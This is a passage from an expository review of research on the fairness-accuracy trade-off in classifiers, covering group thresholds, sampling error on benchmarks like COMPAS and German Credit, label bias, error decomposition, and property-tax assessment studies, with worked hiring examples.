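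Cruz and Hardt's remedy, called unprocessing, takes the scores from the fairness-trained model and chooses new group thresholds purely for accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the fairness constraint had lowered it by two points. One can then apply fairness thresholds to the same scores, allowing the same gap between groups as the original method, and compare the accuracy of the two methods.

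On every dataset, varying the thresholds of the model with the most accurate scores gave results that matched or beat those of all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. On three of the five census datasets, that model had been trained with a fairness method. Such methods can therefore be useful, but in these tests they helped by producing more accurate scores rather than by finding a better way to trade accuracy for fairness.

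Some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary models of the same type. Cruz and Hardt suggest that computing time may be one reason, since one of the leading methods took about ten times as long to train. Comparing such a method with a quickly trained baseline could show no loss of accuracy from fairness, or even a gain.

Their tests covered equalized odds on tabular data, not images or text. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested demographic parity on Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs. They scored each method by how much of the range of good accuracy-fairness combinations it covered (higher is better). On Adult, thresholds scored 0.79, and two methods that build fairness into training scored 0.76 and 0.72. On COMPAS, thresholds scored 0.76, and the other two scored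 0.84 and 0.82. Thresholds also scored lower than at least one of the two on each set of photographs.

But thresholds beat both rivals on all four datasets on a second measure, which penalizes a method for its bad combinations. Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the rival models either, so better scores may explain some of the rivals' wins. Their own method trains a model to produce features that suit group thresholds, then applies the thresholds. It beat plain thresholds on both measures on every dataset, though only barely on one measure for Adult. This qualifies Cruz and Hardt's advice, because it suggests that the most accurate model is not always the best one to put thresholds on, especially for images.

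Other recent work mostly supports thresholds. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that group thresholds are the best possible rules for a wide range of fairness measures, however the developer builds the model. They also describe a method that ended up applying different thresholds to the groups without access to group membership. For some measures, though, the best rule selects people below a threshold, and so prefers weaker candidates to stronger ones from the same group. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on models trained with artificial records, which developers generate to protect real people's privacy. Adjusting the finished model's decisions was the most reliable approach there, although one such method gave erratic results.

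### How far are existing methods from the best possible?

Comparing methods with each other doesn't show whether all of them are poor. Sharma and colleagues therefore used their threshold formulas to estimate the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness. The estimate requires only each person's group and probability of the positive outcome, so there is no need to train a fair model.

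Sharma and colleagues estimated a curve showing the best accuracy possible at each level of fairness, using simulated data, a set of images labelled by many people, and the Adult dataset. Most of the existing methods they tested fell short of the curve. Many were less accurate than the estimated optimum even with no fairness requirement, possibly because of overfitting, so part of the accuracy loss attributed to fairness may be ordinary modelling error. One method appeared to beat the curve for demographic parity, but the researchers explain that this method estimates a different limit, which real classifiers may not be able to reach.

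The curve for Adult is less reliable than the one for simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. The researchers had to estimate Adult's probabilities with a simple model, and a better model might yield a better curve.

### Differences between datasets

The same fairness constraint can reduce accuracy slightly on one dataset and substantially on another. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, give the example of two communities, one with equal crime rates across racial groups and one where historical factors have made them unequal. A model that treats the groups alike should lose more accuracy in the second community. They conclude that it makes little sense to apply a single limit, such as a gap of at most 10 points, to every dataset.

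Lin and Booth show a related effect with simulated data. When the strongest predictor of the outcome also revealed group membership, error rates ranged from about 10% to 30% as they strengthened the fairness penalty. When the strongest predictor was unrelated to group membership, error rates ranged only from about 18% to 25%.

The number of groups also matters. On census data for predicting income, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups. With only the two largest groups, white and black people, the gap was 16 points, so a researcher who leaves out smaller groups starts with a smaller gap to close.

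The choice of threshold can also change the result. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) plots fairness measures for the Adult dataset at many thresholds and shows that the equal opportunity gap fluctuates considerably. Giving some training examples more weight than others made most of the gaps smaller and steadier, with little change in balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases.

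### Sampling error and old benchmarks

Taufiq and colleagues tested the same model on two random samples of the COMPAS data and got two different trade-off curves. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse. They recommend drawing a confidence interval around the curve and calling a method inferior only if its results fall outside the interval.

For accuracy alone, one of the formulas they use gives a margin of error of

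√[ln(2/α) / (2n)]

where n is the number of people in the test set and α is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. With α at 5%, Lin and Booth's COMPAS test set of about 3,500 people gives a margin of 2.3 points either way, three times the loss they report. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the formula is cautious and two models tested on the same people share many of their mistakes. Gaps between groups are harder to measure than overall accuracy, because each group is only part of the test set.

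The margin is much larger for small benchmarks. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) includes results for German Credit, a dataset on loan applicants, with a test set of 200 people. For a test set of that size, the formula gives a margin of almost 10 points, and a few changed predictions can noticeably alter the fairness results.

German Credit also has problems that a larger sample would not fix. Its records date from 1973–1975, and Cruz and Hardt refused to use it partly because coding errors make it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. The 2026 framework nevertheless uses gender as the protected trait. Cruz and Hardt also avoided COMPAS, because other researchers had found biased measurements and features that reveal the outcome.

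Studies of the COMPAS data use different samples. Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted violent crime for 3,377 defendants, Chouldechova used 6,150 defendants, and Lin and Booth used 11,750 records. Their results are therefore not directly comparable, and because the samples overlap, the results don't independently confirm one another.

### Small losses, many changed decisions

Accuracy measures only the net effect of a change, so new mistakes and corrected ones largely cancel out. Changing the decision for someone with a 0.5 chance of success doesn't affect expected accuracy, but it matters a great deal to that person.

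With 10,000 applicants in the running example, the employer changes 1,000 decisions to reach demographic parity by selecting more people from group B. About 400 of these decisions go from wrong to right, and 600 go from right to wrong. Accuracy falls by two points, from 72% to 70%, while one applicant in ten gets a different decision.

The proportion in Broward County is almost the same. Detaining 30% of 3,377 defendants means detaining about 1,013 people. If detention rates are equal, about 172 of those detained (17%) are people who would have gone free under a single threshold. Because the total is fixed, another 172 people who would have been detained go free. The rule therefore changes the outcome for about 344 defendants, or one in ten. The detention rate rises from 18% to 30% for white defendants and falls from 40% to 30% for black defendants.

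Lin and Booth's accuracy loss of 0.7 points is about 25 fewer correct predictions in a test set of 3,500. If the two groups were the same size, narrowing the demographic parity gap by 4.9 points would require changing at least 86 predictions. Those changes could include about 55 new mistakes and 30 corrected ones, and the true numbers could be much higher.

A study can directly report how many decisions a fairness constraint changes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the share of detainees affected, and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) lists an intervention rate beside its performance results. An employer would need a figure like this to know how many applicants the constraint affects.

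## Is the loss real if the recorded outcomes are biased?

Biased labels can make a fairness constraint look costly when it in fact improves decisions.

In the running example, group B's 0.4 band has 20 people, and the records show 8 of them as good employees. Suppose the true number is 12, because managers recorded a third of the band's good workers as poor. The band's true rate is then 0.6, and the employer should select it. If the employer selects the band to reach demographic parity, with 60 people from each group, recorded accuracy falls from 72% to 70%, but true accuracy rises from 70% to 72%.

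The employer sees only the fall in recorded accuracy, and can't tell which way of satisfying a constraint is right. Selecting 40 people from each group gives the same recorded accuracy, 70%, but a true accuracy of only 68%. The same problem can arise with equal opportunity. The way to achieve it that lowers recorded accuracy least is to reject about 14 more people from group A and select no more from B, which lowers true accuracy from 70% to 68.6%. Selecting about 16 more people from B instead would have raised true accuracy to 71.6%.

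### When equal opportunity finds the best rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when learning from biased records under a fairness constraint produces the most accurate rule for the true outcomes. In their model, the features divide applicants into strong and weak. A strong applicant turns out to be a good employee with probability 1 − η, and a weak one with probability η, where η is below one half. Both η and the share of strong applicants are the same in the two groups, so the base rates are equal. The most accurate rule selects every strong applicant and rejects every weak one. The signs of a strong applicant may differ between the groups, so the employer can't simply learn them from group A, whose records are accurate, and apply them to the other group.

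Group B's records can be biased in two ways. Some of B's good employees may be missing from the records (under-representation bias), or managers may have recorded some of them as poor (labelling bias). In both cases, every good employee from B is equally likely to be affected, whatever their features.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, η is 0.2, and managers recorded half of B's good employees as poor.

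| | Group A: people | Group A: good employees | Group B: people | Group B: good employees | Group B: recorded as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Only 20 of B's 50 strong applicants have good labels, a rate of 0.4. An ordinary model with group membership as an input therefore rejects everyone in B.

| Rule | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
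|---|---|---|
| Select strong applicants from A only | 77.5% | 65% |
| Select strong applicants from both groups | 72.5% | 80% |
| Reject everyone | 62.5% | 50% |

Selecting only from A violates equal opportunity, because it selects 80% of A's recorded good employees and none of B's. Selecting the strong applicants from both groups satisfies it, because it selects 80% of the recorded good employees in each group (40 of 50 in A and 20 of 25 in B). Rejecting everyone also satisfies it, but lowers recorded accuracy much more. The constraint therefore leads the employer to select the strong applicants from both groups, which lowers recorded accuracy by 5 points and raises true accuracy by 15 points.

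This works because managers mislabelled strong and weak applicants at the same rate. The people in B who still have good labels are therefore a representative sample of all B's good employees, and the true positive rate calculated from them is correct. Equalized odds fails because it also requires equal selection rates among people with poor labels, who in B now include many good employees. The best rule selects 40% of the people with poor labels in B (30 out of 75) and 20% in A (10 out of 50), so it violates equalized odds.

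Severe bias can defeat equal opportunity as well. For labelling bias alone, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

(1 − η)(1 − rν) > 1/2

where r is B's share of all the people in the data and ν (nu) is the share of B's good employees whom managers recorded as poor. The left-hand side is the share of strong applicants, in both groups together, who have good labels. Here it is 60%. If managers had mislabelled four-fifths of B's good employees, it would be 48%, and the constraint would lead the employer to reject everyone. True accuracy would then be 50%, compared with 65% for the unconstrained model.

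A large group A protects against this, because rejecting its strong applicants would lower recorded accuracy too much. If B makes up at most a third of the data and η is below a quarter, training with the constraint finds the best rule however severe the two biases are, as long as some of B's good employees are correctly recorded as good.

The running example breaks two of the model's assumptions because the true base rates differ (56% and 48%) and managers mislabelled people in only one band. That is why equal opportunity pointed the employer in the wrong direction. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, and they also assume unlimited data.

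Sharma and Deshpande (*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, 2024) prove that Blum and Stangl's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that η can vary from person to person, provided it stays below a limit and the base rates remain equal.

For data of any shape, they let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided, at a fixed penalty for each. Suppose the ideal classifier of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the true outcomes, and the bias meets Blum and Stangl's condition with the penalty in place of η. Training on the biased records under the equal opportunity constraint then gives the same decisions as the ideal classifier for everyone the ideal classifier decides on. But in the running example, an employer might have to leave the two middle bands undecided, which contain 80 of the 200 applicants, including everyone whose treatment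 is in dispute.

Sharma and Deshpande also consider repeated bias. In the example with strong and weak applicants, if a second round of reviews again halved B's good labels, exactly half of all strong applicants would have good labels. The constraint would then no longer single out the best rule.

### Mislabelled employees and missing ones

Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity as a remedy for either kind of bias, but they are too pessimistic about using it against labelling bias. In their model the best rule selects the same share of each group, so in the example above it satisfies demographic parity, and no other rule that does so has higher recorded accuracy. This is because, as Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to be fair?*, changing people's labels does not change their features, so a rule has the same selection rates in the biased records as in accurate ones.

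Missing records have a different effect. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 are good employees, and the features identify them perfectly, but half of B's good employees are missing from the records. The right rule then selects 50 of A's 100 recorded people but only 25 of B's 75, so it appears to violate demographic parity. To equalise the selection rates with the smallest recorded loss, the employer has to select half of B's 75, including 12.5 poor employees on average. When the employer applies this rule to real applicants, it selects 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A.

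Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If selection bias hurts only one group, the correct model shows a gap in the biased records even when the true base rates are equal, so an employer that forces the gap to zero overcorrects.

The conditions Sharma and Deshpande give for demographic parity don't contradict this, even though the example satisfies them, because their formula counts people in the full population rather than in the filtered records. An employer that keeps every application could do the same, since it can calculate selection rates without knowing how anyone would have performed.

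Simulations by Wick and colleagues (2019), which Favier and colleagues re-examine, fit this account. Wick and colleagues generated data with equal base rates, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and tested the resulting models on both biased and unbiased data. On the unbiased data, fairness and performance tended to rise together. Under selection bias, models that closed the gap between groups in the biased records overcorrected, except for one that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample without labels. That model's performance held steady.

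Favier and colleagues ran simulations, repeating each one ten times. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model alongside a second model that predicts people's groups from the first model's predictions, performed best under label bias but much worse under selection bias. They had expected "reweighing" to do well under selection bias, because it weights the records so that both groups have the same share of successes, which should undo that bias. It did worse than they expected, and they could only guess that the type of model they used was the cause.

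Reweighting can also miss bias altogether. In a case adapted from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the people in each group are good employees, and B has 400 people, 100 of them good. Managers record 50 of the good ones as poor, and the records of 200 of the 300 poor ones are missing. That leaves 200 records, 50 of them with good labels, so B's recorded base rate is still 25%. Reweighting changes nothing, although half of B's good employees have the wrong label. Equal recorded base rates are therefore not proof that the labels are sound. (Equal opportunity still finds the best rule in this case.)

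### Data with two sets of labels

In a simulation, researchers know the true labels because they generated them. Few real datasets contain both a biased label and a more trustworthy one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one that covers 856 school students. Lenders and Calders, who created the dataset, had asked people to predict how well each student would do, and the data also contain the students' actual results.

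Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human predictions, using a range of fairness methods at different strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against other human predictions, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. Methods that looked better against the human predictions tended to do worse against the actual results, so an employer that chose a method by its trade-off on the recorded outcomes could pick the wrong one.

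The set-up resembles an employer training a model on managers' opinions and later finding out how people performed. It is a favorable case for fairness constraints, though, because the researchers chose labels they expected to be biased. The data set is also small, so even a test set of all 856 students would have a margin of error of almost 5 points by the formula in the previous section.

Defrance and colleagues also ran their methods on large US census datasets, which they consider free of label bias, and accuracy again fell as the limit on differences in selection rates tightened. In predicting who has public health insurance, separate thresholds for each group gave 78.9% accuracy when each group's selection rate could differ from the average by up to half, and 77.5% when it could differ by up to one-tenth.

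More recently, *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compared methods on photographs of faces at two levels of artificial label bias. Ordinary training was more accurate than training with a fairness constraint at the lower level (84.8% against 84.3%), but less accurate at the higher level (77.0% against 78.0%). If the test labels are clean, this is consistent with a constraint starting to improve accuracy as bias grows. But another fairness method, FairBatch, was between four and five points less accurate than ordinary training at both levels, so the choice of method mattered more than the constraint.

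### Is the trade-off a myth?

Some critics conclude that the idea of a trade-off is confused. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that if past unfairness shaped the labels, measuring accuracy against them gives a higher score to a model that repeats it. The usual trade-off therefore sets fairness against unfairness, "which is tautological". They give the example of US lenders that refused loans to qualified black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that correctly approves such an applicant is measured as less accurate.

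Cooper and Abrams also accuse researchers of inconsistency, because many cite biased labels as a reason to develop fairness methods and then treat the same labels as the truth when they calculate how much accuracy those methods lose. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature. But "tautological" would be right only if label bias explained the whole recorded gap between the groups. In the running example, correcting the mislabelled band raises B's base rate from 44% to 48%, still below A's 56%. Even with perfect information, an employer would have to make 8 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants to reach demographic parity, compared with 12 if the recorded labels were right.

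The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues in a conference draft, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, that a real trade-off exists only when the target variable is unbiased and closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about, and the definition of fairness does not itself refer to accuracy. Cofone thinks skin cancer detection might qualify, because a biopsy gives a reliable label and demographic parity would force equal diagnosis rates on groups with different rates of melanoma. Hiring often would not qualify, because a model may learn to find people who resemble past hires rather than people who would be good employees.

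Cofone is right about biased targets, but enforcing a definition of fairness based on error rates can still reduce accuracy. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and those rates can be equally low. In the running example, enforcing it lowered accuracy from 72% to 70.6% even when every label was correct.

Inaccurate labels don't necessarily remove the trade-off either. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, at random, in both groups. A recorded chance of 0.4 then corresponds to a true chance of 0.375, so selecting someone from that band reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.25 instead of 0.2. Selecting all 20 people reduces it by five, while the records show a loss of four. Random errors that affect everyone alike make the recorded loss too small.

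Cofone's argument works better for crime. Models meant to predict reoffending usually predict arrests, and Cofone cites extensive evidence that police arrest black suspects more readily than white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests to calculate the 9% rise in violent crime for Broward County, so some of that rise may reflect policing rather than crime. It is hard to say how much, because the estimates Cofone cites vary widely. In some, the gap in the probability of arrest is 9% to 22%, while in others black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested.

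### How much bias would it take?

If labels are biased, a constraint improves decisions only when the bias runs in the right direction and is large enough, so it isn't enough to show that the labels might be biased. The table below varies the true rate of group B's 0.4 band and keeps everything else in the running example the same.

| True rate in the band | What managers did | True accuracy, one threshold | True accuracy, 60 from each group |
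|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Overrated some poor workers | 73% | 69% |
| 0.4 | Rated everyone correctly | 72% | 70% |
| 0.5 | Underrated a fifth of the good workers | 71% | 71% |
| 0.6 | Underrated a third of the good workers | 70% | 72% |

The recorded figures are 72% and 70% in every row. Demographic parity improves decisions only if managers underrated more than a fifth of the band's good workers. The recorded labels alone can't show whether they did.

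The direction of the bias is not always obvious. Rambachan and Roth showed that a manager who is prejudiced against a group, and so hires only its very best members, can leave records that overstate how well the group performs. A constraint that favored the group further would add to the error.

Favier and colleagues show that records can rule out some explanations. If managers mislabel the same share of B's good employees whatever their features, then no type of applicant from B can have a recorded success rate above the share of good employees that managers label correctly. In the running example, B's top band has a recorded rate of 0.8, so managers can have mislabelled at most a fifth of B's good employees. Since B's recorded base rate is 0.44, its true base rate is then at most 0.44 ÷ 0.8 = 55%.

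That rules out only the theory that the groups are equally good and managers underrated B but rated A correctly, in which case both groups would have A's base rate of 56%. If managers also overrated some of A's poor workers, a shared base rate from 45% to 55% would fit the records. The test also doesn't cover mislabelling that affects only some kinds of applicants, such as those in a single band.

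Fairness constraints can also backfire when the sample is unrepresentative. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study training data that underrepresents one group. The constraint requires equal error rates, which usually means more mistakes in the larger group and fewer in the smaller one.

Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and a constrained model has 16% for both. If the minority makes up 40% of real applicants, the ordinary model's overall error rate is 18%, so the constraint helps. If the minority makes up 20%, the ordinary model's rate is 14%, so the constraint hurts. The two models have the same overall error rate when the minority makes up 30%. To tell whether the constraint will help, an employer would therefore need to know each group's share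 of future applicants, and not only that its records contain too few people from one group.

Maity and colleagues also show that a constraint involving finer distinctions, such as comparing error rates separately for good and poor employees, can reduce real accuracy even when the ideal model satisfies it. The same happens in Blum and Stangl's model when the bias is so severe that the constraint leads the employer to reject everyone.

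### Two assumptions about ability

People who accept the mathematics can still disagree about whether an employer faces a real loss, because they make different assumptions about how records relate to ability. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe these assumptions in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016). They distinguish the qualities that a decision-maker cares about but can't observe, such as intelligence, from the measurements used in their place, such as SAT scores.

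One assumption, "what you see is what you get", holds that the measurements reflect the underlying qualities faithfully. The other, "we're all equal", holds that the groups don't differ in those qualities, so any gap between them comes from the measurements. (Favier and colleagues use the second phrase differently, to mean that people with the same features have the same chance of success whatever their group.)

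If the recorded outcomes are accurate, the two-point loss in the running example is real. If the groups are equal, at least part of the recorded gap is an error, and a constraint that corrects the right people's labels or decisions will improve accuracy. The truth may also lie between these two assumptions. If a third of one band's good workers are mislabelled, the true gap in base rates is 8 points instead of the recorded 12, which is enough to turn a loss into a gain.

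The two sides may also disagree because they want to predict different things. In the hostile workplace described earlier, some employees perform worse and managers record this accurately. The labels are accurate about performance in that workplace but understate what those employees could do in a better one. An employer that wants to fill its present jobs can therefore call the labels accurate, while a critic who cares about people's capabilities can call them biased. More careful ratings would not resolve this disagreement.

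## When can better data or another model improve both fairness and accuracy?

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy applies only to models on the Pareto frontier. An employer whose model falls short of the frontier can improve both at once.

Suppose the employer in the running example has a badly trained model that rejects the 20 people from group B who have a 0.6 chance of being good employees. It selects 60 people from A and 20 from B, a ratio of 0.33, and its accuracy is 70%. Selecting those 20 people as well raises the ratio to 0.67 and accuracy to 72%. The employer could instead select 60 people from each group and keep accuracy at 70%. An employer must give up accuracy to narrow the gap only if it already has the 72% model.

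Many real models probably have room to improve. Most of the methods that Sharma and colleagues tested fell short of the frontier the study estimated, even though the methods' developers were trying to reach it. An employer can train a better model on the same features or collect new information about its applicants.

### Noise, bias and variance

Which of these will help depends on why the model does worse for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. The gap between two groups is then

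gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

Variance is the error that comes from having a limited sample. If applicants each have a 0.6 chance of being good employees, the best rule selects all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. An employer that has records of five such people and follows the majority outcome has a 32% chance of seeing mostly poor employees and rejecting everyone. On average, this adds 6 percentage points to the error rate. With 25 records it adds 3 points, and with 100 it adds less than half a point. An employer with 100 records from group A and five from group B will therefore make more mistakes about B, even if the applicants are equally predictable. Collecting more records from B reduces these extra mistakes.

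Bias, in this technical sense, means the error that comes from a model too rigid to express the real pattern, rather than prejudice. A weighted sum has to give a credential the same weight for everybody, even if the credential predicts success only for people early in their careers. More records won't fix this error, but a richer model that can vary the weight by career stage might.

Noise is the error that even the best rule makes with the available features. In the running example, the best rule overlooks 21% of the good applicants from A and 36% of those from B, and noise accounts for the whole difference. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap on average without more information or some added bias or variance. Most fairness methods therefore work by making decisions worse for one group. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes sense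 only if the model is already close to the best possible and the developer can't measure anything else.

They tested these ideas on the Adult census data with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and did not include sex as an input. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. But they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates, compared with about 6 and 8 for the full dataset.

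Chen and colleagues looked for missing features by searching for types of people with unusually large gaps between women's and men's error rates. Among executives and managers, the model misclassified 41% of high-earning women as lower earners, compared with 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it misclassified 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may predict pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that finer job categories could help, though they did not test this.

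Their other case studies point to different remedies. For predictions of book review ratings, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. For predictions of deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, larger samples narrowed only some of the gaps between ethnic groups. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, which suggests that collecting more detail about those patients could help.

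Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples, but noise and bias are much harder to tell apart. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it can't detect managers' prejudice in them.

### When one group's outcomes are harder to tell apart

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity to a difference in "separability", meaning how well the features distinguish good applicants from the rest. They measure it by Chernoff information, which approximates how small the error of the best rule can be:

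C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, over u between 0 and 1

Here P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features x among unqualified and qualified people in one group. C is zero if the distributions are identical and increases as they overlap less.

In their example, applicants take an exam. Qualified people average 4 points in both groups, but unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. Scores in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. C is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the other. If half of each group is qualified, the best cutoff is 2 points for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. At those cutoffs, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group score below the cutoff, compared with 6.7% in the other.

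Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalises those rates, but in that group the share of unqualified people selected rises from 6.7% to 15.9% and accuracy falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. Suppose these applicants also take a second test, on which qualified people average one point more than unqualified people. Equal opportunity then lowers accuracy by less, and the group's accuracy is 92.7%. If the averages on the second test differed by about 2.6 points, the two groups would be equally predictable and equal opportunity would no longer conflict with accuracy.

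Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature increases a group's separability exactly when it contains information about the outcome that the existing features don't. Rescaling an old test score or combining it with another recorded score adds no such information.

They also prove that for any fair classifier of this kind, there are "ideal" data on which it would be the most accurate. Because such data always exist in theory, their existence is no evidence that they describe real applicants.

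### A new test in the running example

More information can improve accuracy without improving every measure of fairness. Suppose the employer introduces a work-sample test. The test splits people with a 0.4 chance into two equal groups, one with a 0.7 chance and the other with a 0.1 chance. It also splits people with a 0.6 chance into two equal groups, with chances of 0.9 and 0.3.

| Who takes the test | Accuracy | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio of selection rates | Good applicants selected, A | Good applicants selected, B |
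|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72% | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 79% | 64% |
| B's 0.4 band | 74% | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 79% | 80% |
| The 0.4 band in both groups | 76% | 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 91% | 80% |
| The 0.4 and 0.6 bands in both groups | 80% | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 86% | 73% |

Testing only people from B narrows the gap most, but it treats applicants differently because of their group. Testing everyone just below the threshold is less problematic and still improves both accuracy and the ratio. Testing both bands raises accuracy most and helps good applicants from both groups, but it does not change the ratio.

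### Property taxes in 2,844 counties

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether accuracy and fairness improve together. The test concerns property taxes and uses data on 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties.

Counties estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. Owners of cheaper homes tend to pay too much, partly because assessors have limited information. Suppose two houses look alike from the street, but one would sell for $100,000 and the other for $300,000. An assessor who can't see inside might value both at $200,000. The first owner then pays twice the proper tax and the second pays two-thirds of it, a pattern economists call regressive.

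Smith and colleagues compared assessments with sale prices using three standard measures of regressivity, and counted less regressive assessments as fairer. Counties with more accurate assessments generally had fairer ones, but about 98% of counties were regressive on one of the measures.

They then ran two experiments. In both, they trained a separate model for each county on older sales and tested it on the most recent year's sales. The first compared a simple linear model that used three features of a property, such as its size and age, with one that used up to 12 more. The second started from the county's existing assessments and added census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education, but not race. It left out 17 states that cap increases in assessments. Both experiments left out counties with fewer than 100 sales.

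| Information added | Counties tested | Clear change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

When extra property features made a clear difference, accuracy and fairness improved together more than 99% of the time. In over half of the counties, though, accuracy and fairness did not both change clearly. The census data helped in about one county in seven, but they are free and already public. Adding them also lowered the average assessment in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. Without data on individual owners, the researchers could not tell whether Black homeowners benefited.

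### What the property-tax result leaves open

This is a regression problem, in which the model predicts an amount instead of sorting people into categories. Its fairness measures compare cheap homes with expensive ones rather than one protected group with another, and they are closely tied to accuracy.

One of them, the log coefficient, shows how far assessments lag behind prices. If it is −0.4, a home worth 10% more has an assessment only about 6% higher. Smith and colleagues derive a formula for how it changes between two models. If both have the same average error, the improvement in fairness is proportional to

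(Var_new − Var_old) + (MSE_old − MSE_new)

Var is the spread of the predictions and MSE is their mean squared error, both for the logarithm of the price. A more accurate model is therefore fairer unless its predictions are much less spread out. Adding useful features usually spreads predictions further apart, because the model can distinguish more homes. For an ideal regression, the log coefficient is minus the share of the variation in prices that the model fails to explain, so more accuracy always means more fairness. This explains much of the 99%, but not all of it, because real models are not ideal and the results also held on other measures.

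Accuracy can still improve while fairness gets worse. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real mistakes, but mostly for owners of expensive homes.

A perfectly accurate property valuation model would also be perfectly fair by these measures. Selection rates in hiring aren't tied to accuracy in this way, so a perfectly accurate hiring model can still fail demographic parity. The property models also had a lot of room to improve. In a 2019 survey that Smith and colleagues cite, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where offices already work close to the frontier.

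### Very simple models

Replacing a model that uses only a few features with a more complex one may improve both fairness and accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) call a scoring rule simple if it groups people who match on certain features, ignores their other features, and gives them all the group's average score. They prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule is at least as good at every admission rate and strictly better at some, in both the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

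One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 40 applicants then look identical, 20 from an advantaged group and 20 from a disadvantaged one. Twelve of the advantaged applicants and eight of the disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a 0.8 chance of success, and those with weak essays have a 0.2 chance. The simple rule, which ignores the essays, gives everyone a score of 0.5. If the college admits eight people at random, it expects four successes and four disadvantaged students. If it reads the essays and admits the eight disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, it expects 6.4 successes and doubles the number of disadvantaged students.

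The proof works the same way, by separating disadvantaged people who are better than their score, or advantaged people who are worse than theirs, from the rest. The better rule may need to use group membership. In the example, reading all the essays and admitting the 20 strong writers would give the disadvantaged group only 40% of the places, compared with 50% under random selection.

Simplicity also creates a reason to discriminate. An applicant's group adds no information if the college reads the essays, but it does if the college doesn't read them, because the average chance is 0.56 in the advantaged group and 0.44 in the other.

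These results assume that people with the same full set of features are equally qualified, regardless of group, and that good features are less common in the disadvantaged group. They also assume that the true chances of being qualified are known. With few records, a complex model may have so much variance that a simpler one does better.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

An employer may be able to narrow the gap without collecting new data. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) discusses how models with the same accuracy can work differently and make different predictions about the same people. The two models at the start of this section were both 70% accurate, but one had a selection ratio of 0.33 and the other a ratio of 1. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

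This variety comes from choices about features, training records and type of model, and from the random numbers that many training methods use. It can persist as models get more accurate, though it shrinks close to the limit of accuracy, where all models approach the single best rule. Black and colleagues explain that most models are far from that limit, and that developers often improve accuracy with more flexible models, which are more sensitive to chance details of their training.

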